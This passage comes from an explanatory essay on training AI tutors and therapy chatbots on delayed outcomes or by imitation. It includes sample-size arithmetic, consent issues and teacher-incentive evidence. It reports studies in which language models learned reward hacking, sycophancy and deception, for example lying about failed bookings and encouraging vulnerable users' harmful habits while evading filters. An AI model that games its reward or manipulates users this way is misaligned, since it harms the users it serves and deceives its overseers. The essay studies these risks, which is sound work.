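*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* comes closer to training on learning itself. Its reward, as described in *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, is the difference between learners' test scores after the course and before it. The scheduling paper reports that its system compared well with two other ways of assigning activities when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together, which is a more modest finding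 than a clear gain in learning.

#### Sixty years of learned sequences

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to use data to find the best order for lessons. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson described a program that taught German vocabulary. His model placed each word in one of three states for each student: unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. At every step, the program chose the word most likely to become permanently learned with one more practice. Although it planned only one step ahead, this method was still suited to preparing students for a delayed test because the model accounted for forgetting.

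By the end of 2018, researchers had compared learned sequences with other sequences in about 40 controlled experiments. The learned sequence did better than every comparison sequence in 21 of them, there was no clear difference in ten, and a comparison sequence did better in one. In the rest, the results were mixed or the learned sequence helped only weaker students.

Learned sequences have succeeded mostly on simple problems that psychologists understand well. They outperformed the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments with tasks like vocabulary flashcards, where each item stands alone and good models of forgetting exist. When later topics depended on earlier ones, as in a course on fractions, no learned sequence clearly outperformed all the alternatives. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a clear gain for students overall.

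Weak comparisons also account for part of these results, since an experienced teacher's order of topics is much harder to beat than a random one. About 70% of the experiments that found a benefit compared the learned sequence only with a random order or with other learned sequences that had no record of success, compared with 35% of the experiments that found no benefit.

#### How small the choices were

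In all these systems, experts had already reduced teaching or therapy to a short menu.

| System | What it chose | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Back-pain therapy | One of 3 session types each week | Steps and interference from pain |
| Python course in Taipei | One of 4 levels of difficulty | Matching the experts' target difficulty |
| German vocabulary | The next word | Words permanently learned |

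A system that holds a conversation has far more options than one that chooses between three kinds of phone call. With just two reasonable choices for each word, a tutor could write more than a billion different 30-word replies. Success in choosing between the three kinds of call is therefore little evidence that a system could learn from results how to conduct the call.

The rewards in the back-pain and Python trials were also available within minutes or days. The researchers used the delayed outcomes (disability at six months and the final exam) only to check whether the systems had worked. The design is sensible, but it leaves training a tutor or therapist directly on delayed outcomes largely untested.

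### Which reply earned the mark

Working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result is called *credit assignment*. In a school year of 150 sessions with 20 replies each, the simplest method gives all 3,000 of the tutor's replies to one student the same weight:

```
weight of each reply = student's mark − average mark
```

If the average mark is 60, training makes every reply given during the year to a student who gets 70 more likely, including one that confused her, and every reply to a student who gets 50 less likely, including the best explanation he ever received. With enough students these mistakes cancel out, because helpful replies are somewhat more common in good years than in bad ones. But a single reply affects a June mark far less than illness, sleep or a change of classroom teacher does, so this can take a very large number of students.

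Developers can shorten the wait by training a second model to predict the June mark from the conversation so far. If the prediction is 62.0 before a reply and 62.5 after the student has answered it, the reply's score is half a mark. This gives each reply its own score, but the tutor is learning from a prediction. If the second model predicts higher marks for students who sound confident, because such students tend to do well, the tutor can raise its scores by getting students to sound confident.

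Adak and colleagues describe two related methods. One rewards a reply according to the predicted chance that the student will get the next question right. The other continues the conversation from the same point several times with a simulated student and compares the outcomes. Both are faster than waiting for long-term results, but they are only as good as their model of the student.

Ordinary records can also bias the results of any of these methods. Tutors explain more to students who are struggling, and struggling students get lower marks, so explanations will appear to do harm. Adjusting for earlier marks helps, but it can't correct for differences the company hasn't recorded. The most reliable solution is to choose between replies at random, at least some of the time, so that stronger and weaker students are equally likely to get each one.

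### How many people it takes

Suppose a company randomly gives half its students one tutor and half another, with n students in each group. Measured in standard deviations of the exam mark, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). For an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%:

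```
d = 2.8 × √(2/n)
n = 2 × 2.8² / d²  ≈  15.7 / d²
```

The rule of 16/d² for planning a trial is this formula rounded up. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people:

| What differs between the groups | Difference in exam marks (standard deviations) | Students in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The whole way of tutoring | 0.2 | About 390 |
| The whole way of tutoring, with a smaller effect | 0.1 | About 1,570 |
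| One of ten replies that together add 0.2 | 0.02 | About 39,000 |
| One of 3,000 replies that together add 0.2 | 0.00007 | About 3.5 billion |

The first two rows are feasible for a well-funded trial. *Telehealth and Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy-Based Treatments for High-Impact Chronic Pain* (2025) enrolled 2,331 patients to compare usual care, an online course, and therapy by video or phone. With equal groups, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.14 between any two, but it can't show which sentence in a session helped. The last row is an extreme case because some replies surely matter more than others, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones.

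Finding out what works for whom takes even more students. Suppose half the students are anxious, and guiding questions help the calm ones by 0.2 standard deviations more than they help the anxious ones. Detecting that difference takes about 1,570 students with each tutor, four times as many as detecting an overall difference of the same size. In the Taipei trial, beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from the adaptive sequence and students with experience gained 0.008. The standard error of that gap is roughly 0.14, so it could be due to chance even with 770 students.

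These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect. Training can improve a tutor without proof that every change is an improvement, as long as changes help more often than they hurt. With 390 students in each group and a true difference of only 0.05, the better tutor would get better results in about three comparisons out of four. A company that always adopted the winner would improve its tutor on average, though about a quarter of the changes would make it slightly worse.

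Developers can also test habits instead of sentences. A tutor that always asks for the student's own attempt before giving a hint does so hundreds of times a year, and the effects may add up to something measurable. A company can test several habits in one trial, and use every student in every comparison, by randomly assigning each habit separately. But if it tests twenty useless habits at the 5% level, it should expect one to appear to make a difference by chance.

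### Millions of users and their consent

But AI companies can have far more than 390 students. With two million, split equally between two tutors, a company could detect a difference in results as small as 0.004 standard deviations. If it divided the students into 500 types, it could detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations within each type, which no single school or clinic could do. Data pooled on this scale could make it practical to use results to personalize an AI's approach, at least to types of people.

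The calculation counts only users whose results the company knows. If one student in a hundred shares an exam mark, two million become 20,000 and the smallest detectable difference rises tenfold, to 0.04. The students who share their marks may also differ from those who don't. If one tutor drives struggling students away, the marks of those who remain will make it look better than it is. The Taipei trial began with 1,047 students and reported on 770, after leaving out those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others. Its researchers could check that losses were similar in both groups because they knew who had enrolled and which sequence each student had.

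A company does know, for all two million users, whether they came back, how long they stayed and which replies they liked. These measures cost almost nothing to collect, so companies will be constantly tempted to train on them and call them results. But they are poor proxies for long-term results, and more data would make the measurements more precise without making them better proxies.

Large experiments on users have raised problems of consent before. For one week in 2012, Facebook showed 689,003 people either fewer cheerful posts or fewer gloomy ones in their news feeds and measured the emotional words in what they then wrote. The effects were at most about 0.02 standard deviations, detectable only because the groups were so large. Facebook treated agreement to its general data policy as consent. After a public outcry, the journal that had published the experiment expressed concern that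 participants might not have had a proper chance to refuse.

A tutor or therapist trained on delayed outcomes would require more of its users than that. They would have to let the company choose between methods partly at random, even when it suspected one was better. They would also have to let it keep their conversations, link them months later to exam marks or symptom scores, and use both to change how it treats other people. For a therapy patient, this means linking private conversations to a health record. For a fifteen-year-old, a parent would normally have to agree as well. Withdrawing is also difficult, because deleting a student's records doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

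Researchers can get consent on a smaller scale. A university ethics board approved the Taipei trial, and the students gave informed consent. All of them had volunteered, according to The Hechinger Report. A company could ask for consent in the same way, but it would have fewer users, and they might be more enthusiastic than most.

The number of options also matters here. The patients in the back-pain trial could have read a description of all three kinds of session before agreeing to take part. Nobody can write such a description for a chatbot that can try any sentence and may learn which users are easiest to sway.

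## How training on results can teach manipulation

A chatbot can learn which users are easiest to sway even if nobody wants it to. During training it tries many different replies, and some of them change what a student believes, how hard she works, which course she takes or whether she comes back. Some of those changes raise the measured score. Training then makes the replies that came before high scores more frequent, whether the student got better at algebra or gave it up. The developer doesn't have to intend for students to give up, and the model doesn't have to plan it.

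A tutor's job is to change the student, so a developer can't remove an AI tutor's incentive to influence her without also removing the reason for training it on results. Whether a tutor trained this way helps or harms the student depends on whether helpful ways of changing her earn higher scores in training than harmful ones.

### The mechanism in the invented example

For the stuck student, playing on her fear of failure has the highest measured score, 9, so a system trained until it always makes the highest-scoring move will choose it, even though its true benefit is −5. If the developer could measure true benefit, the same training would teach the system to ask the guiding question, which has a true benefit of 6, compared with 4.29 for a perfect imitator.

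Training usually gets there gradually. Suppose the tutor starts with the practitioners' habits, and each round of training multiplies the probability of every move by a factor that rises with its score. The probabilities then follow this rule:

```
probability of a move = f × e^(β × score) / (sum of f × e^(β × score) over all four moves)
```

Here f is how often practitioners make the move, e is about 2.718, and β (beta) is how much training the tutor has had.

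| Amount of training (β) | Guiding question | Playing on fear | Average measured score | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1% | 4.73 | 4.29 |
| 0.25 | 51% | 3% | 5.10 | 4.53 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 7% | 5.53 | 4.45 |
| 1 | 59% | 30% | 6.68 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 9% | 91% | 8.73 | −4.01 |

The tutor improves at first, because guiding questions are common and score better than explanations, while the fear tactic is still rare. A developer who checked the students then would be encouraged. After that, the measured score keeps rising while the benefit to students collapses, so a developer couldn't detect the problem from the score alone. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target.

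### People whose preferences change

The score in that example was an exam mark, but often it is the person's own judgement, which the system can also change. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function determines how good each action is. Their model has a separate reward function for each frame of mind the person might be in, and the AI's actions affect which frame of mind comes next.

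Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each further one +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, and each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, the total is:

```
total = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)
```

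The total reward for converting Bob is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans only one step ahead leaves him alone, while one that plans three or more steps ahead converts him and keeps him converted. If there is no last step but later rewards are discounted, converting him yields more reward than leaving him alone whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

More generally, if changing someone loses c points at first and then gains g points at every later step, the change raises the total once more than c/g later steps count. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a person with two possible frames of mind who can't return to the first. If the average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, the change always raises total reward over a long enough horizon.

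Judging results by what a person wanted at the start can reinforce unhealthy preferences. Suppose a developer trains a therapy chatbot to satisfy the preferences that a client called Charlie has now. If Charlie approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind. This is a serious problem in therapy, where clients often need to change what they approve of.

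Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either permits bad influence in some cases or is too cautious to be very useful.

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person's final judgement of everything | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| The person's initial judgement | It can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
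| The judgement the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone's judgement improve beyond that, and some bad influence remains possible |
| The judgement at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't alter how it develops | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| The judgement of the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| One judgement that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
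| Every judgement the person could come to hold, each of which must prefer the AI's behaviour to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

These proofs use small invented cases. They show that none of the eight objectives is safe and useful everywhere, but not that a real tutor trained on one of them would do harm. They are also less relevant when the score doesn't come from the person's own judgement. Converting Bob raises the score because Bob does the rating, whereas a student who comes to adore her tutor gets no extra exam marks for it.

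### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real language models learn to manipulate users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as those users would. Training then made the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. In each of four settings, the researchers repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

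| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a habit the user wanted to indulge, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip with software that fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying cigarettes | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
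| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's earlier safety training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful replies, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage the harmful habits of the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It told the two groups apart by a short description of each user, which portrayed the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say the vulnerable users were gullible.

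The model was personalizing its replies, which is what developers hope a tutor or therapist will learn from results. It got the highest ratings when it treated the two kinds of user differently, so training taught it to do that. Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and a standard test set may not contain any.

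The safeguards did poorly. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting. It improved the model's results on standard safety tests, though, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. The researchers also tried four versions of a filter that used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

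Tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. Having the model write out its reasoning before it answered didn't help much either. The reasoning usually presented the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful aim.

The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harm. The experiments therefore show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues call the risky-advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful step always enjoyed it. More generally, AI models simulate people poorly. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which tested them against real users' records, found that they overestimate engagement and underplay negative and unusual behaviour. Real users might complain more and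 so discourage a manipulative chatbot, but simulations are likely to get the reactions of a vulnerable minority wrong.

A milder version of the problem has happened with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

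OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The user trial couldn't reveal the problem because it and the new reward both largely measured whether people liked the replies.

### Tutors that learned to give answers away

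The same process can make a tutor worse without any manipulation. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) paired an AI tutor with a simulated student working on mathematics problems. They rewarded the tutor based on how often the student solved the problem afterwards, while the student could still consult the conversation.

Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations and raised the student's success rate by 11.3 percentage points. After training that rewarded only solved problems, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations and raised the success rate by 36.2 points. Tutors trained with little or no penalty for poor teaching often stated the answer or reduced the problem to a trivial question such as "2+3=?", even when their instructions forbade it. With a moderate penalty, the tutor gave away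 the solution in 10.6% of conversations and still raised the success rate by 25.3 points.

A tutor that gives students the answer has learned an easier way to raise the score than the one the developers intended, as happened in the therapy conversations. This isn't manipulation, though, because the student usually knows they were given the answer and may have asked for it.

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to design a better test, one that a tutor couldn't pass by simply stating the answer. Their simulated student had to solve a new problem of the same type and could consult only its own side of the conversation, so being told the answer to the old problem should be of little use. The researchers also withheld the reward from any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or made a factual error.

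When they dropped that second rule and kept the better test, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% under both rules. The simulated student's gain hardly differed (0.23 and 0.25, where 1 would mean getting every new problem right). The student did about as well after copying a solution as after working one out, so giving the answer didn't lower the tutor's score, and training didn't remove the habit. A real student would probably learn less by copying, so the test alone might work better with people. The comparison also rests on one training run of a small model for each version.

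Some of the results also favor training on outcomes. When the researchers trained their largest model with both rules, requests that the student justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of its teaching moves, and guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. The rules discouraged giving answers, but nothing in the reward mentioned justification. The tutor learned to ask for it because doing so raised the score, and education researchers already recommend this method.

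*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tutor for medical students also exploited its reward early in training. The final reward scored each reply against several criteria and added a large penalty for critical failures, such as unsafe medical content. The share of replies penalized for such failures fell from 8–12% early in training to below 2%.

Tutors can also learn to give too much away by copying people or language models. In one of Macina and colleagues' benchmarks, human tutors used about 29% of their moves to give answers or solve the problem jointly with the student. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, most of them general-purpose, with students who pressed for shortcuts. The average rate of teaching failures was 17.7% for single questions and 77.8% in longer conversations where the pressure gradually increased.

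### From quick approval to delayed results

Most of this evidence concerns rewards that arrive within minutes. Williams and colleagues and OpenAI used immediate approval, as do most experiments that reward models for persuading people or winning an audience. These are failures of training on short-term rewards. They are strong evidence against rewarding a tutor for pleasing students, but much weaker evidence against rewarding it for what students can do at the end of the school year.

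Experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that waiting for the outcome removes much of the problem. The researchers trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who were choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's full description. A shopper's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature they wanted, and up to 1 for getting that feature at the lowest price.

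When the shoppers rated the advice straight away, training raised their satisfaction, but their true benefit fell below zero. In one case the chatbot said two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. When the shoppers rated the advice after learning what they had bought, satisfaction and true benefit both rose, and the chatbot said truthfully that none of the televisions was suitable. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. In a study with human participants, the chatbots trained on later ratings also left people better off and more satisfied.

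Liang and colleagues explain that an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations. Delaying the rating worked because the later rating depends on whether the television really has 8K resolution, which the chatbot can't change. Their method works even if a model simulates the outcome inaccurately, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper.

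Delaying the evaluation protects people when the later evidence is independent of the system, but in tutoring and therapy it often isn't. A therapy chatbot may talk to its client every week until the day he fills in the questionnaire. The therapy is meant to change how he sees his own life, and he can't check directly whether he is better. Because the chatbot has been influencing him all along, his delayed rating is hardly independent.

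### Teachers rewarded for exam results

Exam marks are delayed outcomes, and schools have attached money and penalties to them for decades. Teachers aren't AI systems, but unlike the chatbot experiments, these incentive programmes involve real students and whole school years.

The clearest failure is cheating. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago public school test results for suspicious answer patterns and sudden gains that vanished the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives made cheating more common.

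People rewarded for results can follow the rules and still achieve little of lasting value. *Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, describes a randomized trial in rural Kenya of prizes for teachers whose students did well in exams. The teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but did not come to school more often or set more homework. Their students scored higher on some exams during the programme but lost the advantage after it ended.

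A similar programme in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had much better results. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, in *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), found that after two years, students whose teachers could earn bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than students whose teachers could not. They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, and on both routine questions and questions that required understanding. Drilling alone would not easily explain these wider gains.

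In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming and colleagues followed Texas students whose schools were all rated under the same rules into adulthood. Schools in danger of the lowest rating raised their exam scores, and their students were later more likely to complete a four-year degree and earned more at 25. Schools close to a higher rating tended instead to place low-scoring students in special education, which exempted them from the exam. Those students later completed less education and earned less. Exempting them is a real-world parallel to a tutor steering a struggling student into an easier course.

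Rewarding people for delayed results therefore doesn't always corrupt teaching. It does when there is an easier way to raise scores than teaching well, and teachers found such ways even though most presumably cared about their students. An AI tutor would have fewer chances to alter an answer sheet, but it could try far more tactics than a teacher can. Training would strengthen any that raised scores, unless another part of the reward penalized them.

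### Which delayed outcomes can be gamed

| Delayed outcome | How a system could raise it without the intended benefit |
|---|---|
| The same unaided exam for every student, set and marked by outsiders | Drill likely questions, or discourage weak students from sitting it |
| The exam in whichever course the student chose | Steer the student to an easier course |
| An interview with a clinician who doesn't know which treatment the client had | Lead the client to play down his symptoms |
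| A symptom questionnaire the client fills in | The same, or make the client want to please the chatbot |
| Satisfaction after six months | Lower the client's expectations, or make him feel grateful |
| Still using the service after six months | Make the client dependent, or turn him against other help |

An outcome is harder to game when it doesn't depend on the person's opinion of the system, when outsiders choose the test, and when nobody can avoid the test or swap it for an easier one. In the invented example, the fear tactic scores 9 because it moves the student to an easier course, where marks count the same as in the harder one. A developer could correct that. If every student sat the same algebra exam, moving her to the easier course would probably lower her mark, and the guiding question would score highest.

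If marks follow a bell curve and the weakest tenth of students drop out, the average mark of those who remain rises by about 0.2 standard deviations, although nobody has learned anything. That is as much as one might hope to gain from a year of better tutoring. A system rewarded for the average mark could gain as much by discouraging struggling students as by teaching well. The Kenyan programme guarded against this by giving absent students a low score, and a larger share of students in its schools sat the exam.

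Continued use is the worst measure in the table, because dependence raises it directly. Long-term satisfaction is better, since people eventually notice some kinds of bad advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help against flattery that users come to see through, but it won't help against flattery they continue to enjoy, because satisfaction is still measured by what users report.

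Results are easier to check in education than in therapy. An examiner can test a tutor's claim that a student can solve equations by giving her some to solve. Therapists mostly hope to change things like sadness or fear, which are known mainly from what the client says, and even an independent clinician has to rely on the client's answers. Developers can also use records of sleep, work or hospital visits, but a person can return to work and still be miserable.

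Even an exam that nobody can cheat on measures only learning, so training on its scores would reward a tutor for frightening a student into learning more algebra. Improving the exam can't fix this, because it already measures her algebra accurately. The developer would also have to measure something else, such as her anxiety or whether she objects to how the tutor treated her.

### What a longer horizon changes

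A longer horizon can both discourage and encourage manipulation. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the first effect with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today, but users who feel cheated click less later. A system trained only on today's clicks will use clickbait, but it can learn to avoid it if later clicks are included. They note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon discourages manipulation only if the harm eventually lowers the system's score, and it also gives slow manipulative tactics time to raise that score.

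Training an AI tutor on long-term results can discourage flattery while encouraging the tutor to make a student dependent on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score is the sum of a student's ratings of her tutoring sessions. Flattering her adds 1 point today but subtracts 0.1 points in every later session, as she stops believing the praise. Discouraging her from asking teachers and friends for help subtracts 10 points today, because she resents it, but adds 0.1 points in every later session, because she comes to rely on the tutor.

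| Sessions that count | Net gain from flattery | Net gain from discouraging other help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −10.0 |
| 50 | −3.9 | −5.1 |
| 150 | −13.9 | +4.9 |

Over one session, flattery raises the tutor's score. Over 50, neither flattery nor making the student dependent raises it, but over 150, making the student dependent does. The safe range around 50 sessions depends entirely on the numbers in the example, which nobody would know for a real student. With other numbers, both tactics could raise the score over the same number of sessions. If the score were an unaided exam, dependence would probably lower it even over 150 sessions, since the tutor wouldn't be there to help. Scoring a tutor over a long period is therefore much more dangerous when the score is based on ratings or continued use than when it is based on a test of what the student can do alone.

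Training on short-term results can also remove good teaching. In Macina and colleagues' experiment, each training conversation covered one problem and ended with a test, and the tutor stopped setting students independent work altogether. Independent work helps over a series of problems, but here it used up time before the test.

There is little direct evidence on long horizons. Most of Williams and colleagues' conversations lasted one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. They attributed this to their training method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. It is hard to trace a student's mark in June to a tutor's reply in October, which gives some protection for now because it makes slow manipulation as hard to reinforce as patient teaching. Any method that can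 link good teaching to its later results will also be able to link manipulation to its results, and will reinforce both unless the measured outcome distinguishes between them.

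## How imitation can teach manipulation, and a direct comparison

An AI tutor trained by imitation may manipulate a student even though nothing directly rewards it for changing her. The practitioners it copies may have manipulated their own students. It may have learned from them how to plan, then planned something they never would. It may have picked up manipulation from the text used in its earlier training. And if its developer chose the training transcripts by their results, those results indirectly shape the tutor's behavior.

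### Manipulation in the demonstrations

Therabot's second version traced people's problems to their parents because therapists in its training videos did. A model could learn to guilt-trip people in the same way. Deleting manipulative demonstrations would help, but someone has to recognise them first. Whether a method is manipulative depends largely on whether the person would reject it if they saw what was being done, and for several respectable practices that is hard to tell.

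A tutor might tell a student who is about to give up that her last step was clever. If it was clever, the praise is true, and she would hardly mind learning that the tutor timed it to encourage her. If the step was ordinary and the tutor only wants her to book another session, the praise works by giving her a false belief, and most students would resent that. Plenty of real praise falls in between, such as a warm phrase that a tutor uses with everybody and each student takes personally. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how much the student would mind finding out, which varies from person to person.

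Copying can also turn honest praise into flattery. If a tutor praises only good answers, and about a third of all answers are good, a model that can't tell which ones are good will learn to praise about a third of answers regardless of quality.

Paradoxical instructions are harder to judge. Some therapists tell a client with insomnia to lie in bed and try to stay awake, because straining to fall asleep can keep people up. The therapist can explain this beforehand, so there is no hidden tactic for the client to reject. But suppose she tells a stubborn client that he probably isn't ready to change. She doesn't believe this, but says it because she expects him to prove her wrong. This exploits his contrariness and works only while he doesn't realize what she is doing. He might object if he found out that week, yet thank her a year later when he is well.

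The definition of manipulation doesn't specify when to ask the client whether he approves. Asking afterwards is too lenient, because a therapist who changes what a client approves of can get his approval for almost anything. It seems better to ask whether he agreed at the start to methods of this kind. If he didn't, the remark was manipulative even though it helped him.

A running coach might tell a runner in front of the squad that she has let everyone down. The coach hides nothing, but pressures her through her fear of losing the others' respect. One runner may have asked for a hard coach and would defend this one. Another would hate being treated this way and stay only because leaving would be even more shameful. The coach manipulates the second runner but not the first, though the remark may hurt both.

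In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead use a fixed list of 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they class as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, discouragement, social punishment and creating dependency.

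An AI judge can apply a list like this to thousands of transcripts. But it would probably flag the coach's remark as social punishment whether or not the runner had asked for such treatment, and flag the therapist's remark as discouragement even if she had meant it. It might also miss unearned praise. A developer can delete threats and provable lies, but judging the harder cases requires knowing what the practitioner believed and what the person had agreed to, and transcripts often show neither. Deleting every doubtful case would be safer, but it would also remove some good teaching and therapy.

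### Copying someone who plans

A good coach chooses her words to serve an aim she has for her client. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a competent copy of such a person should contain an approximation of the process behind her decisions, and that this process involves planning. The approximation won't be exact, and a planner with slightly wrong aims could be dangerous. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or cares about a goal only up to a point, and an AI might learn her way of planning without the limit.

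A model trained to imitate human tutors could fail to learn a limit they observe. For example, the tutors may want their students to get good marks but refuse to frighten them to achieve it. If fear would rarely have helped, tutors with this scruple and tutors without it would produce almost the same transcripts, so the model could learn the simpler aim of getting good marks. It would then behave well until it met a student who would get better marks if frightened, and it would frighten that student.

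Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that behaviour no human shows is poor imitation. Their paper is about an AI that takes control of humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept that outcome. A model that did this would be easy to tell apart from a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

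They also argue against Krueger that a model has to account for its whole training set, and that it is simpler to treat all of the data as human choices than to treat most of it that way and a few contexts as perfect planning. Human planning also looks nothing like perfect planning. Someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper still doesn't seize the world's resources to get it right.

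This is a strong reply about extinction, but it doesn't cover manipulation, which people do practise. A model that wore a client down over six weeks might be an excellent imitation of some coach. Cohen and Hutter also point out that an imitator can compute a plan without carrying it out, since it computes the plan only to predict what a person would do. In a conversation, however, the client receives the prediction as a reply, so a model that correctly predicts a manipulative coach's next sentence carries out the next step in the coach's plan.

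Their reply does limit how far a copy is likely to drift. A tutor that manipulated constantly, or by methods no human tutor uses, would be a bad imitation, and training would tend to correct it. Small increases are another matter. If human tutors play on fear in 1% of their replies and the model does so in 2%, its average loss rises by only:

```
0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.02)  +  0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.98)  ≈  0.003
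```

In the invented example of the stuck student, even a perfect imitator has an average loss of 0.99, because it can't predict for certain which of the four moves a tutor will make. A developer could easily overlook an extra 0.003, and training would do little to remove it. Imitation therefore protects people much better against bizarre schemes than against a modest increase in things practitioners already do.

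The danger Krueger describes has been argued for but not yet observed. Krueger is very uncertain how much it matters, and notes that mistakes in the copy may be fairly harmless, that the person being copied may rely on information the model lacks, and that developers could use only models that can't easily learn to plan.

### What the model already knew

Companies usually build a tutor from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, including sales scripts, propaganda and advice on getting one's way. Wei and colleagues had such models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and try to persuade an AI juror to convict, using a fixed list of evidence. Before any training in persuasion, the models made up about one claim per trial. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked two small models for sales pitches. Before any training for sales, about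 1% of one model's pitches and 2% of the other's misrepresented the product.

Imitation removes such habits only to the extent that the demonstrations provide a training signal against them, and that signal can be weak. If human tutors never play on fear but the model still does so 1% of the time, its average loss is only 0.01 higher than it would be without the habit. In situations unlike any in the transcripts, there may be no signal at all. Suppose 2% of situations are of this kind, and the model manipulates in 5% of them. A student who receives 3,000 replies in a school year would then get about three manipulative ones, although no human tutor had demonstrated manipulation.

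Wei and colleagues measured how much clean demonstrations help. They set aside 200 trials for demonstrations, had models argue them, and used an AI judge to discard every conversation that contained a misaligned strategy. They then trained two small models to imitate 614 of the clean conversations, generated by either the model itself or the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. They also gave the models instructions defining every strategy, so the table also shows the effect of the instructions alone.

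| Change in misaligned strategies per trial | Smaller model (4 billion parameters) | Larger model (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions, and copying its own clean conversations | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions, and copying GPT-5.4-mini's clean conversations | −45.1% | −16.4% |

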